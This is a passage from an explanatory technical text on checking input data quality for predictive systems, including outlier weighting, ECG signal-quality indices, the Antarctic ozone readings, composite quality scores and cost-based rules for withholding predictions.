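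If the errors follow a bell curve, good observations differ from the forecast by at least 3.3 standard deviations about nine times in 10,000. A service that receives 100,000 observations would therefore flag almost 90 good ones. Some of these could be the most valuable of the day, because they come from places where the forecast is wrong.

For this reason, a service may give a suspect observation less weight instead of deleting it. Suppose 2% of observations contain a gross error, such as a typing mistake, and these errors are spread evenly over a range of 40 degrees around the forecast. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an observation is sound. A sound observation gets a weight of 1.5² / (1² + 1.5²) = 69%, because the thermometer is more accurate than the forecast. The service can multiply this weight by the probability that the observation is sound. The table compares this method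 with one that deletes every observation more than three standard deviations from the forecast.

| Thermometer | Probability that it is sound | Estimate if the service deletes suspects | Estimate if it reduces their weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 °C | 99% | 12.1 °C | 12.1 °C |
| 15 °C | 90% | 13.5 °C | 13.1 °C |
| 16 °C | 63% | 10.0 °C | 12.6 °C |
| 17 °C | 19% | 10.0 °C | 10.9 °C |
| 18 °C | 2% | 10.0 °C | 10.1 °C |

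The 16 °C reading is more likely to be right than wrong, yet the deletion rule discards it. Deletion also makes the estimate jump from 13.7 to 10 °C when the thermometer reading rises from 15.4 to 15.5 °C. Reducing the reading's weight instead avoids the jump, but the weight depends on the assumed 2% rate of gross errors. If that rate were 10%, the probability that the 16 °C reading is sound would fall to 24%.

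Neighbouring stations can help show whether the thermometer or the forecast is wrong. If three of them also read about six degrees above the forecast, it is much more likely that the forecast missed the arrival of warm air than that four thermometers failed in the same way at once.

### Two programs reading the same heartbeat

A single sensor can also provide redundancy if two programs analyse its signal in different ways. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a curve with a sharp spike at each beat. One beat detector might look for steep slopes, while another measures the length of the curve within a short window. On a clean recording both find the same beats, but noise from movement or a loose electrode tends to affect them differently.

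A *signal-quality index* can measure how well they agree. The program counts two detections as a match if they are close in time, for example within 150 milliseconds, and then calculates:

index = matched beats / (beats found by A + beats found by B − matched beats)

Suppose detector A finds 12 beats in ten seconds, detector B finds 13, and 11 of them match. The index is 11 / (12 + 13 − 11) = 0.79. A system that requires 0.9 would reject these ten seconds and could take the heart rate from the oximeter instead.

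The index measures only whether the beats are easy to find, so it can be high when the recording is wrong. If a program resends an hour of clean ECG with new timestamps, the two detectors will still agree. If both mistake a tall wave after each spike for another beat, they will agree on double the true heart rate. An electrode that has come off may leave a flat line in which neither detector finds a beat. The formula then becomes 0/0, so the program needs a separate rule for this case. The index can also be low on a good recording, because some dangerous heart rhythms have oddly shaped beats that one detector misses.

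Developers usually test such an index on recordings that experts have graded by eye. Its accuracy can be misleading if most of the recordings are clean. If 900 of 1,000 recordings are clean, an index that accepts everything is 90% accurate but finds none of the bad ones. A hospital therefore needs separate detection and false-alarm rates. It should also know how the index performs on patients with abnormal rhythms.

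### The low ozone readings that were true

When two sources conflict, the more surprising reading may be correct. The best-known example is the ozone hole over Antarctica. In the popular account, NASA's software rejected the satellite's very low ozone readings as errors, and nobody at NASA noticed until British scientists published their ground measurements in May 1985. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018), written by two of the NASA scientists involved, disputes that account.

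They agree that the software flagged the readings. It calculated total ozone using 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height. The totals in these profiles ranged from 200 to 650 Dobson units, where 100 units correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground level. The software could not reliably process values far outside that range. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017) writes in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* that the software flagged values below 180 units, and that no observation before 1983 had been below 200.

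The readings from October 1983 waited months for processing because computers were slow and digital data links were lacking. Bhartia and McPeters say that processing took place in June 1984, while Gavin Schmidt says it began in August. In both accounts, the NASA team noticed the large number of flags and investigated. After ruling out a fault in the satellite, the team compared the satellite's readings with those from a ground station at the South Pole. The station reported about 300 units, which was normal and roughly twice the satellite's figure.

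The ground station's data were wrong because its staff had read the wrong channels on the instrument, and its scientists withdrew the data in 1986. At the time, however, the NASA team had two sources that disagreed, and the one it trusted as "ground truth" was wrong. The satellite carried two ozone instruments, but both relied on the same standard profiles, so flags on one did not independently confirm flags on the other.

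Other stations could have settled the disagreement. Scientists at Japan's Syowa station had measured low ozone in 1982, but few people noticed their results. In October 1983 the British team wrote to a NASA centre asking whether satellites could confirm its low readings from Halley Bay. That centre did not manage the satellite instruments, and there is no record that anyone forwarded the question to the people who did. New data from the South Pole finally supported the satellite readings in October 1984.

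The NASA team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference in December 1984, five months before the British paper appeared. That submission is stronger evidence against the popular account than the recollections of people defending their own work. The British team still published first and was the first to suggest why the loss occurred only in spring.

Gavin Schmidt blames poor communication between research groups more than excessive trust in software. That seems fair, though the limited range of the profiles made true readings look like errors. The team could extend the profiles to lower values and recalculate the ozone because NASA had kept the original measurements. They could not have done so if the software had deleted the flagged measurements or replaced them with a normal value.

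### When someone changes the data on purpose

Accidental faults are not designed to evade checks, but a person who knows how a check works may be able to design a bad input that passes it. Defenders therefore combine safeguards that rely on different kinds of evidence.

*Authentication* confirms who sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way. In one common method, the sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender calculates a short code from the key and the message, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If the codes differ, the message changed on the way. A time or serial number in the message also lets the receiver recognise an old message that arrives again.

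*Provenance* is the recorded history of a value: which person or device produced it, when, and what each program did to it. An independent source provides another measurement of the same quantity. The table shows how the three safeguards apply to the falsified blood pressure in the constructed example, where a true value of 90 was recorded as 120, and to an accidental fault that produces the same error.

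| Safeguard | An intruder alters the value in transit | A staff member invents the value | A faulty cuff reads 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | detects the change if the key is still secret | accepts the value, since the sender is genuine | accepts the value, since nobody altered it |
| Provenance | can show that the value no longer matches the original | shows who entered it and that no device recorded it | shows which cuff to inspect |
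| Independent source | shows a disagreement | shows a disagreement | shows a disagreement |

The second measurement looks best here because the table is based on the assumption that it is sound and that the intruder cannot reach it. If both pressure readings pass through the same compromised computer, their agreement is little evidence that they are correct. Provenance establishes where data came from and what happened to them, but, as Gopinath and colleagues point out, it doesn't prove that the recorded values are correct. Seven of the 27 studies in their review used methods for verifying sources or recording their history, but these methods were only weakly linked to the checks that run while a system is in use.

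A check's detection rate on accidental faults is a poor guide to its detection rate on deliberate ones. A check that flags 95 of 100 randomly corrupted records could catch almost none of an informed adversary's changes, because the adversary has no reason to choose them at random. A realistic evaluation gives an authorised test team full knowledge of the check and measures how much the team can change the model's output without causing a flag.

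The answer can help designers choose a tolerance. Suppose the ward compares each recorded pressure with a reading from a second, protected cuff, which correctly shows 90 at 18:00. With a tolerance of 10 mmHg, the highest false pressure that could pass is 100. The model would then return 52% instead of 60%, and the ward would still page a doctor. With a tolerance of 15, a false pressure of 105 could pass, which would lower the probability to 49%, and the ward would not page a doctor. The smaller tolerance limits the harm from an undetected change but causes more false alarms from ordinary differences between cuffs.

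### When the reference contains the fault

Suppose one of the ward's blood pressure cuffs read 15 mmHg too low throughout the year the hospital uses as reference data. The cuff still reads too low this year, so its average matches the reference and a check on each cuff's average finds nothing wrong. When a technician repairs the cuff, its average rises by 15 mmHg and the same check raises an alarm.

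A few bad records in the reference data can hide a fault. With the conformal *p*-value from the previous section, a hospital that has 999 reference inputs and a limit of 0.01 flags a new input if no more than nine references score as high or higher. A heart rate of 0 from a disconnected sensor may have the highest score, but if the same fault appears ten times in the reference data, the next case gets a *p*-value of at least 11/1,000 = 0.011 and passes.

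A reference that updates itself can adjust to a gradual fault and miss it, as with the feed that lost 1% of its rows every day. Comparing a slowly drifting cuff's readings with a fixed reference from the first month would show the drift clearly, but it would also flag real changes in the patients.

Bad data can affect the model as well as the check. Gopinath and colleagues describe a simulation by Kabashkin of aircraft hydraulic monitoring, in which several participants jointly trained a model without pooling their data. As a sensor drifted over successive rounds of training, the share of faults the model found fell from 91.1% to 78.3%. Removing the influence of the bad data recovered much of the loss. This suggests that a faulty sensor can damage later versions of a model, but the simulation did not test whether a check built on the same data would miss the fault.

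Gopinath and colleagues suggest remedies including separate trusted reference data, provenance checks, redundant sensors and checks during training. A hospital could keep a small set of readings that staff have verified with calibrated instruments, and compare every new reference set with it before use. It should also keep flagged inputs out of the reference set until someone has investigated them. If it left them out permanently, rare but real cases would continue to look like errors.

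A test can miss a calibration error if it uses the same instrument as the calibration, which may have happened with the faulty sensor on the Lion Air aircraft. A repair shop had calibrated the sensor with an instrument that could measure angles either from a fixed zero or relative to a starting position. Investigators found that someone may have left the instrument in relative mode. The shop could then have set the sensor to the wrong angle, and the final test would not have revealed the mistake. The repair manual now requires a final independent check. Before the 737 MAX returned to service, the FAA also required airlines to test both sensors on every aircraft with a fixture that holds the sensor's vane at known angles.

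## Combining checks into a data-quality score

By 18:00 the constructed ward could have a dozen check results for one patient, such as that the lactate measurement is ten hours old, the two heart-rate sensors agree, and the pressure is within its limits. A doctor with only a minute cannot weigh them all, and a program needs a fixed rule for acting on them, so many systems combine the results into a data-quality score. The choice of formula matters because the same results can produce a high score under one formula and a very low one under another.

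### Four dimensions and how to measure them

Most scores start from *quality dimensions*, the separate respects in which data can be good or bad. Wang and Strong's *Beyond Accuracy* (1996) judged data by their fitness for use. As Gopinath and colleagues explain, it sorted the dimensions into four categories: intrinsic, contextual, representational and accessibility. These cover, roughly, whether data are correct in themselves, suit the task, are easy to interpret and are available to the user.

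Later lists are longer. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), an international standard, has 23 entries, including balance and representativeness. European standards bodies adopted the text unchanged in May 2025 as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). ISO/IEC's final draft covers both training data and the live data a model receives. Each organisation chooses the dimensions it needs and sets limits that suit the intended use. The *Data Quality Good Practice Guide* (Gregório and Duncan, 2026), from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, uses a list of 19 dimensions and stresses that data good enough for one purpose may be inadequate for another.

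Four dimensions appear on nearly every list. The table shows how the ward could measure them for a week in which it expects 1,000 lactate results.

| Dimension | Meaning | The week's lactate results | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | values match the truth | a reference laboratory repeats 200 tests, and 190 agree within the tolerance | 0.95 |
| Completeness | expected values are present | 900 of the 1,000 results are there | 0.90 |
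| Consistency | values do not contradict one another | 882 of the 900 satisfy every rule that links fields | 0.98 |
| Timeliness | values are recent enough for the task | the average result has used up a quarter of its shelf life | 0.75 |

Accuracy is the hardest of the four to measure on live data. *The Five Facets of Data Quality Assessment* (Mohammed, Ehrlinger and colleagues, 2024) points out that most accuracy measures need reference data that show the true values. A ward has no such reference when the model makes its prediction, so many live "accuracy" scores actually measure how plausible a value is. They give a low score to a true lactate of 26 and a perfect score to a heart rate reading stuck at 80.

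A completeness score can also be misleadingly high if a program counts only empty fields as missing and leaves out what Mohammed and her co-authors call hidden missing values, such as −99 or the defaults described earlier.

### What the numbers need before anyone adds them up

Heinrich, Kaiser and Klier's demand for interpretability, mentioned earlier for measures of age, applies to every component of a score. Arithmetic imposes further conditions.

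All the components of a score must use the same scale, with the same end representing good data. *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (Bayram, Ahmed and Hallin, 2025), a study of a Swedish steel plant, defines accuracy as the share of anomalous values and completeness as the share of missing values, so perfect data score 0 on both. But it defines consistency as the share of consistent values, so perfect data score 1. A plain average of the three would give perfect data 0.33 and the worst possible data 0.67. The study combines the components differently, and the printed formulas may be slips, but a designer should calculate the score of perfect data first to catch such mismatches.

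Averaging also assumes that equal steps on a scale mean equal changes in quality. Completeness meets this assumption, since a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 loses as many values as a fall from 0.3 to 0.2. Letter grades may not, because the gap between A and B could be much larger than the gap between B and C.

Scores for small groups have to combine correctly into scores for large ones. Suppose one hospital ward has 10 records, half of them complete, and another has 990 records, all complete. The average of the two ward scores is 75%, but 99.5% of the records are complete. A hospital that wants to describe its records should therefore weight each ward's score by the number of records in the ward.

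Two analysts who score the same data should get the same result. This requires written definitions, such as how much a repeated lactate test may differ from the first. The errors a score prevents should justify the time and money spent producing it. Sending every blood sample to a second laboratory would give the ward an excellent accuracy score, but the results might arrive after the doctor needed them.

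Mohammed's team separates measuring data quality from judging whether it is sufficient. A completeness of 0.90 may be sufficient for a monthly ward report, but it is irrelevant for one patient whose lactate is missing.

### Mean, minimum and product

Each component score runs from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). The three simplest ways to combine the scores are to average them, take the lowest, or multiply them.

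| Component scores | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0.1 | 0.775 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.41 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |

The mean lets good components make up for a bad one. This is reasonable if the fields can stand in for one another, as three thermometers in a room can, but dangerous if the model depends on the field that failed, because 0.775 looks almost as good as 0.8.

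The minimum of the component scores always reflects the worst component but none of the others, so a record with one bad field and a record in which every field is bad can both score 0.1.

If each component is the probability that one input is sound, and faults are independent, the product of the components is the probability that all the inputs are sound. For other kinds of score, the product mostly reflects the number of checks. Twenty components of 0.98 have a product of 0.67, so adding more checks like these would lower the score even if the data stayed the same. If two checks respond to the same fault, that fault would also lower the score twice.

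Some designers combine these rules. In *Data Quality Scoring*, Köbis-Riedel, Altendeitering and Beecks built a prototype that averages the weighted mean and the minimum, then converts the result into a label from A to E, like the Nutri-Score on food. In their example, an accuracy of 0.6 and a completeness of 0.3 have a weighted mean of 0.49. The combined score is 0.39, which lowers the label from C to D. They found no established cutoffs for these labels and made each one 20 percentage points wide. They also report that the commercial product Ataccama uses the lowest dimension score as its overall score.

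Their weights show why the minimum is useful. They based the weights on how important data specialists consider each dimension, and timeliness gets only 16% of the total for the four. A data set that is completely out of date but otherwise perfect would therefore have a weighted mean of 0.84, which is an A. Blending in the minimum lowers the score to 0.42, a C, which is still too high if someone needs a current address.

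A *hard gate* avoids this problem by overriding the score whenever a particular check fails. It suits faults that good data elsewhere can't make up for, such as a laboratory result that belongs to another patient or an infant's record sent to a model built for adults. The ward would also need a gate for a lactate value with an unknown unit, since the possible readings differ by a factor of nine.

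Too many gates would block much of the good data. If 20 independent gates each stopped 1% of good records, 18% of good records would fail at least one. Designers can use gates only for faults that make the prediction meaningless and let milder faults lower the score. Whichever rule they choose, the program should keep the result of each check, because a nurse who sees only a score of 0.1 cannot tell which measurement to repeat.

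### Weights that follow the model

In a completeness score, the weight of each field should reflect how much the prediction depends on it. If all fields have equal weight, a missing phone number lowers the score as much as a missing blood pressure, even though the ward's model never uses phone numbers.

Gregório and Duncan describe how metrology, the science of measurement, handles a similar problem. *Sensitivity coefficients* express how much each input affects the result, so analysts can work out how uncertainty in the inputs affects uncertainty in the result. In the constructed model, these coefficients are the weights in the formula for *z*. The weights are not directly comparable, because heart rate varies over a much wider range than lactate. Multiplying each weight by its field's usual spread gives a fairer comparison.

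| Field | Effect of one unit on *z* | Usual spread | Effect of a usual change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.03 | 15 | 0.45 | 31% |
| Systolic pressure | 0.03 | 20 | 0.60 | 41% |
| Lactate | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 | 28% |

These weights are averages, and the same field can matter more in some cases than in others. In the earlier example of the missing lactate, an extra 1 mmol/L raises the predicted risk by nine percentage points at 18:00 but by about one at 8:00. A program can recalculate the effect for each patient by varying the doubtful field within a plausible range and rerunning the model.

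Larger models have no short list of coefficients to read off. Mohammed and colleagues suggest statistical methods that estimate each field's contribution to a prediction, though these can require a lot of computation. A simpler approach is to shuffle the values of one field among past cases and measure how much the model's errors grow. This test can understate the importance of duplicate fields. If a model receives heart rate from both a monitor and an oximeter, shuffling either one alone may barely increase the errors, but losing both could ruin the prediction.

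### A quality score for investment funds

An exchange-traded fund (ETF) is a basket of investments whose shares trade on a stock exchange. *Reliability-Aware ETF Tail-Risk Monitoring* (Zhong and Wu, 2026) presents a service that estimates how badly six ETFs could do on the next trading day. The funds cover US shares, emerging-market shares, gold and US government bonds. For each fund, the service reports a *value at risk* (VaR), the return that the fund should fall below on only 5% of days. If the VaR is −2% and the fund loses 3%, that day is a *breach*.

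The data-quality score *Q* is a weighted sum in which a higher number means worse data:

*Q* = 0.30 × missing fields + 0.35 × contradictory prices + 0.15 × unusual return + 0.10 × unusual volume + 0.10 × stale price

The first component is the share of six critical fields that are missing: the day's opening, highest, lowest and closing prices, its trading volume and its return. The second is 1 if the prices contradict each other, for example if the day's high is below its low. The scores for unusual return and volume are about 0.05 on an average day and 0.5 at three standard deviations from recent values. Any return beyond 15% in either direction scores 1. A price counts as stale after at least two consecutive repeated closing prices.

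Data with a *Q* of up to 0.25 are green, those up to 0.60 are yellow and anything higher is red. The next table applies the formula to single faults on an otherwise average day.

| Fault | *Q* | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.01 | green |
| stale price | 0.11 | green |
| four of the six critical fields missing | about 0.20 | green |
| all six critical fields missing | about 0.30 | yellow |
| contradictory prices | 0.36 | yellow |

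No single fault can turn the score red. Even the two components with the largest weights can hardly do so together, because if every price is missing, there are no prices left to contradict one another. As with the mean in the earlier example, intact components keep the weighted sum low even when one component fails completely. A gate on missing prices would fix this. One advantage of the low weights for unusual returns and volumes is that the score stays just inside the green band during a real crash on record volume.

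The service also calculates an uncertainty score, *U*, from disagreement among five versions of the model, the input's distance from the training data and the recent breach rate. Both scores make the reported VaR more cautious:

adjustment = recent volatility × (0.75 × *U* + 0.50 × *Q*)

The service subtracts this adjustment from the model's estimate. It then reports the lower of the result and a simple fallback, the 5% VaR calculated directly from the fund's last 63 trading days.

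Suppose the model's estimate is −2.0%, recent volatility is 1% and *U* is 0.2. With sound data, the adjusted estimate is −2.16%. If all six critical fields are missing and nothing else changes, it becomes −2.30%. But if the last 63 days give a VaR of −2.5%, the service reports −2.5% in both cases, so the quality score has no effect on the reported value.

Colour-coded alerts go out with the VaR, and data quality is one of several triggers. An alert is orange if the data are yellow, uncertainty is moderate, the breach rate over the last 60 forecasts is 10% or more, or there is a large gap between the model's estimate and the reported VaR. More extreme values of any of these produce a red alert. A day with a stale price may therefore have an alert that the stale price alone would not have caused.

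Zhong and Wu designed their program to always return a prediction, replacing missing values with medians from the training data. They report 100% availability over 4,501 predictions from January 2023 to December 2025, but any service that always returns a number will achieve that, whatever the state of its data. A record full of medians, like the record of 97 averages described earlier, may pass a distance check, so the uncertainty score may not make up for a lenient quality score.

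### What happened when Zhong and Wu damaged the data

To test the quality score, Zhong and Wu damaged each record with a probability of 15%, just before the model used it. They removed two to four fields, set the day's prices equal to one another, or made the prices contradictory. They then compared five versions of the service. The breach counts below are calculated from their percentages, and the target of 5% corresponds to 225 breaches.

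| Version | Breach rate | Breaches (of 4,501) | Breach rate on volatile days |
|---|---|---|---|
| raw model | 5.78% | 260 | 6.56% |
| simple fallback | 4.67% | 210 | 5.56% |
| fallback and quality adjustment | 4.49% | 202 | 5.33% |
| fallback and uncertainty adjustment | 4.44% | 200 | 4.89% |
| full service | 4.24% | 191 | 4.67% |

The damage barely changed the raw model's breach rate, which was 5.80% (261 breaches) on clean data. The test therefore provides little evidence about how well the score protects users from faults that seriously distort predictions.

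Most of the improvement also came from the simple fallback, which has nothing to do with data quality. The full service had 69 fewer breaches than the raw model. The fallback alone prevented 50 of those, and adding the quality adjustment prevented eight more.

A service can have too few breaches as well as too many. If it predicted that every fund would lose all its value tomorrow, it would have no breaches, but the forecast would be useless. The raw model had 35 more breaches than the target, and the full service had 34 fewer. The simple fallback came closest overall. But on the most volatile fifth of days, when caution matters most, both versions with the uncertainty adjustment came closer to the 5% target than the simple fallback did.

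Zhong and Wu also measured *pinball loss*, which penalises a VaR both for breaches and for being needlessly low. The loss was 0.001254 for the full service and 0.001252 without the actions based on the quality score, a negligible difference. Switching off those actions had its clearest effect on orange alerts, which fell from 875 to 668, while red alerts stayed at 154.

Of the three faults, only contradictory prices reliably turn a record yellow. Removing four critical fields adds only 0.20 to *Q*, which would normally leave a record green. The stale-price fault makes prices equal within one day, but the stale-price check looks for closing prices that repeat from one day to the next, so it could miss the fault. Zhong and Wu fixed the weights and limits in advance and acknowledge that they did not test how different values would change the results.

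### Scores that software learns

Bayram's team used software to set the weights. In their study, a plant run by the steelmaker Uddeholm pumps air out of a furnace chamber in cycles of up to 20 minutes. A model uses the first two minutes of pressure readings to predict the lowest pressure the pump will reach, so staff can stop a failing cycle early.

The team scored windows of data on five dimensions: accuracy, completeness, consistency, timeliness and skewness. They combined these with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation in the five scores. This means nobody has to choose the weights by hand, but a dimension that varies a lot doesn't necessarily affect the prediction. If no sensor failed while the plant was collecting its data, for example, completeness would never vary and would get no weight.

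Calculating the five scores for every window was slow, so the team trained a second model to estimate the combined score directly from the data. The full calculation took 802 seconds on the test data, while versions with the learned score and the team's method of detecting drift took 147 to 193 seconds. But a learned score is a prediction, so it can be normal even when the data contain a kind of fault that was absent from its training data. The team's earlier work reduced this risk by adding artificial faults to the training data.

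The names of dimensions can also mislead. Gopinath and colleagues point out that the plant's "timeliness" score compares the distribution of new data with that of reference data and does not measure the data's age. Old readings could therefore get a perfect timeliness score if they followed the reference distribution.

Bayram's team next tested *acceptance thresholds*, minimum scores that data must reach before the main model can train on them. They tried thresholds of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 90 out of 100. The model made the smallest errors with a threshold of 25, which removed the worst data and kept most of the rest. At 90, the filter discarded about 47% of the data and errors rose. These thresholds apply to training data, so the result does not mean the plant should reject live readings that score below 25.

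Bayram and colleagues also report that the quality score correlated with the main model's performance, and they conclude that better data went with better predictions. The highest correlations were 0.82 with the average error and 0.76 with *R*², a measure of how well the predictions fit. But a positive correlation with error means that predictions got worse as the score rose, which is hard to reconcile with the positive correlation with *R*² unless the team reversed a sign somewhere. Neither figure is therefore good evidence that the score works.

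Byabazaire and others built a data-quality score for data shared between internet-connected sensors, then added noise to the data. According to Gopinath and colleagues, the study found that the score fell as prediction error rose, with a correlation of −0.95. Gopinath's team caution that the score was built from data-quality measures, so the result shows only that it tracked the model's error in that experiment.

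Such a high correlation is easier to get with added noise than in ordinary use, because each increase in noise tends to lower the score and raise the error. It also isn't evidence that the score detects other faults. A score that falls whenever readings become more erratic may rise when a sensor freezes, because frozen readings don't vary.

### Testing a score against prediction errors

A score is useful if predictions made with low-scoring data are worse. A hospital can check this by grouping past cases by score and measuring the model's error in each group. If errors are as common among "good" records as among "poor" ones, the score cannot help anyone decide which predictions to trust.

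The hospital should repeat the comparison for each type of fault. In a hypothetical test, staff take 1,000 error-free records, add noise to 900 and hold the heart rate at one value in the other 100. They then measure how much each fault changes the predicted risk, in percentage points.

| Fault | Average error, "good" score | Average error, "doubtful" score | Average error, "poor" score |
|---|---|---|---|
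| noise | 1 (300 records) | 5 (300 records) | 15 (300 records) |
| frozen heart rate | 12 (90 records) | 12 (5 records) | 12 (5 records) |
| both together | 3.5 | 5.1 | 15.0 |

The score fails on frozen heart rates. It rates 90% of them as good, and their average error is the same in every group. The combined row hides this failure because noise is so common in the test that errors still rise steadily overall as the score gets worse.

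When staff add faults to sound records, they know the right answer. With ordinary past cases, they have to compare predictions with outcomes, and any difference in errors between low-scoring and high-scoring records may have another cause. For example, very ill patients may have both messier data and less predictable outcomes, so the model would make more errors on low-scoring records even if the data faults did no harm. Comparing patients who were about equally ill reduces this problem. Staff still need to test ordinary cases, because artificial faults may look nothing like those that occur on the ward.

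Small groups can also give misleading results. If the model is wrong about 4 of 20 patients with a "poor" score, its error rate in that group is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 44%.

Zhong and Wu made this kind of comparison for their uncertainty score. The breach rate was 4.83% on the 662 predictions with elevated uncertainty and 4.27% on the other 3,839. The gap of 0.56 percentage points is smaller than its standard error of about 0.9, so it could easily be due to chance. Pinball loss was about 30% higher in the elevated group, which may partly reflect more volatile markets. They did not report breach rates for green, yellow and red data, so it is unclear whether predictions were worse when the quality score was worse.

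The test cases should come from a later period than the cases used to choose the weights, since weights can fit one period's faults by luck. The team should also change the weights slightly and see how many records move to another grade. In the ETF formula, raising the weight of a stale price from 0.10 to 0.25 would give every stale price a yellow grade. The team should also compare the score with the simplest alternative, such as a count of missing fields. If the count separates good predictions from bad ones equally well, the hospital can use it instead of maintaining a complicated score.

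Once a score passes these tests, the hospital can attach a measured error to each grade. "Poor: predictions in this group were off by 15 points on average" is more useful to a doctor than "quality 0.41", and it helps designers choose the thresholds at which the system acts. The figures apply only to the model the hospital tested. If developers retrain the model to rely more on lactate, an old lactate result will cause larger errors than before, and staff will have to measure the error for each grade again.

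## Deciding when to answer, fall back or withhold

A hospital that knows how large the model's errors are for each grade of data quality must still decide what the system should do with a doubtful input. The system can answer as usual, use a fallback, or withhold, which means giving no prediction and saying so. A flag from an input check isn't enough to decide this, because most flagged inputs may be good, as in the earlier example of 1,000 lactate results.

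A team needs to know how common bad data are before it can decide what to do with a flag. Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive and 1% of them are bad. A check with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% flags 90 of the 100 bad inputs and 495 of the 9,900 good ones. It misses 10 bad inputs, and 15% of its 585 flags are correct. If 10% of the inputs were bad, the same check would flag 900 bad inputs and 450 good ones, and 67% of its flags would be correct.

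### When withholding costs less than answering

Let *r* be the probability that an answer is wrong. If an error costs *E* and a correct answer costs nothing, answering costs *r* × *E* on average. If withholding costs *W*, the system should withhold when

*r* × *E* > *W*, which is the same as *r* > *W* / *E*

Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for rejecting patterns that a program cannot classify reliably, and *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (2023) credits Chow with this cost-based approach. The costs of an error and a rejection matter only relative to each other, so whoever sets the rule just has to decide how many unanswered cases would be as bad as one error.

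Suppose the model is wrong on half of the bad inputs and on 4% of the good ones. Answering all 585 flagged cases would produce 45 errors on bad inputs and about 20 on good ones, so a flagged case has an error risk of 65/585 = 11%. If an error is 20 times as harmful as a withheld answer, the highest acceptable risk is 1/20 = 5%, and the system should withhold. If an error is only 5 times as harmful, the highest acceptable risk is 20%, and the system should answer despite the flag.

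The 9,415 unflagged cases still contain about 381 errors, a risk of 4.0%, and nearly all of these errors come from good inputs. If an error were more than about 25 times as bad as a non-answer, the limit would drop below 4.0% and the rule would withhold every answer. The model would then not be accurate enough for the job, and no input check could fix that.

An error in one direction can also be worse than an error in the other. On the constructed ward, suppose a missed deterioration counts as a loss of 10, a needless page as 1, and withholding as 0.5 because a nurse then has to examine the patient. With a predicted risk of *p*, the average loss is 10*p* without a page and 1 − *p* with one. Withholding therefore has the lowest average loss when *p* is between 5% and 50%. The stuck sensor, the old lactate, the default value and the falsified pressure gave risks between 17% and 38%, so a nurse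 would have visited the patient in all four cases.

But the model gives a risk of 0% for the impossible pressure of 16,070, so nobody would visit. Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are right, but a bad input can make the model's probability badly wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Another option is to measure *r* from past cases with the same flag, as with the 11% above.

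### Coverage and the errors that remain

*Coverage* is the share of inputs that the system answers. Withholding the 585 flagged cases lowers coverage from 100% to 94% and the error rate among answered cases from 4.5% to 4.0%.

If the system estimates the risk of error for each case, the team can choose among many such trade-offs. For example, 1,000 cases might include 600 with an error risk of 1%, 250 with 4%, 100 with 15% and 50 with 40%. The table shows the total loss, counting each non-answer as 1.

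| Highest risk the system answers | Coverage | Errors | Error rate among answered cases | Total cost if an error costs 10 | Total cost if an error costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100% | 51 | 5.1% | 510 | 255 |
| 15% | 95% | 31 | 3.3% | 360 | 205 |
| 4% | 85% | 16 | 1.9% | 310 | 230 |
| 1% | 60% | 6 | 1.0% | 460 | 430 |

Chow's rule selects the rows with the lowest total loss, which have limits of 10% and 20%. To reduce the error rate from 1.9% to 1.0%, the lowest rate, the system has to refuse another 250 cases and avoids only ten errors. A developer who reports an error rate among answered cases should therefore report the coverage too.

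Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rates at different thresholds. Withholding the 100 cases with a 15% risk of error should avoid about 15 errors, so a team that knows how many cases have each risk can add up the expected errors without labels.

Distribution shift can make that sum wrong. If cases in the two lowest groups are three times as likely to go wrong as the system estimates, a threshold of 4% leads to 48 errors in 850 answers, or 5.6%. Coverage stays at 85%, so the usual reports would not change.

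Withholding many answers can reduce errors only slightly. In the runway tests by Dario and colleagues, using all three checks on ordinary test images cut coverage to 59% but lowered the error rate among answered images only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The next table, calculated from the team's results, shows how the checks on image properties and on the network's internal numbers performed together on deliberately damaged images.

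| Damage | Error rate with no checks | Coverage with both checks | Error rate among answered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| slight change in brightness | 28% | 16% | 20% |
| light fog | 24% | 53% | 24% |
| medium frosted blur | 39% | 67% | 41% |
| heavy frosted blur | 41% | 23% | 43% |
| medium defocus blur | 42% | 0% | no answers |
| heavy random noise | 82% | 0% | no answers |

Under frosted blur, the checks did no better than refusing images at random. Under defocus blur and heavy noise, they prevented every error, but only by refusing every image. Dario's team consider a high rejection rate acceptable for damaged images because such damage is relatively rare. But fog can last for a whole landing, so the checks would refuse one image after another, and the crew would need another way to find the runway.

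### Thresholds set at a percentile

Many teams set a threshold at a percentile, such as the lowest 5% of quality scores in the reference data, instead of measuring error risks. About 5% of the reference records fall below that threshold by definition, even if all of them are perfect. Among 10,000 good new records from the same source, the check will flag about 500.

If the program recalculates the percentile every day, it flags 500 of the 10,000 records even on a bad day. When 2,000 records are damaged, at least 1,500 of them pass.

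Yasuno (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models for Understanding Current Damage and Scoring Priority*, used percentiles in a system for inspecting bridges in Japan. A model writes a description of the damage in a photograph, and a second program turns the description into a repair priority. Before the second program runs, a check rejects descriptions that are very short or have other faults. Yasuno set the minimum length at 98 tokens (words or parts of words), the 5th percentile of 800 test descriptions. The check then rejected 35 (4.4%) of the same 800 descriptions as too short.

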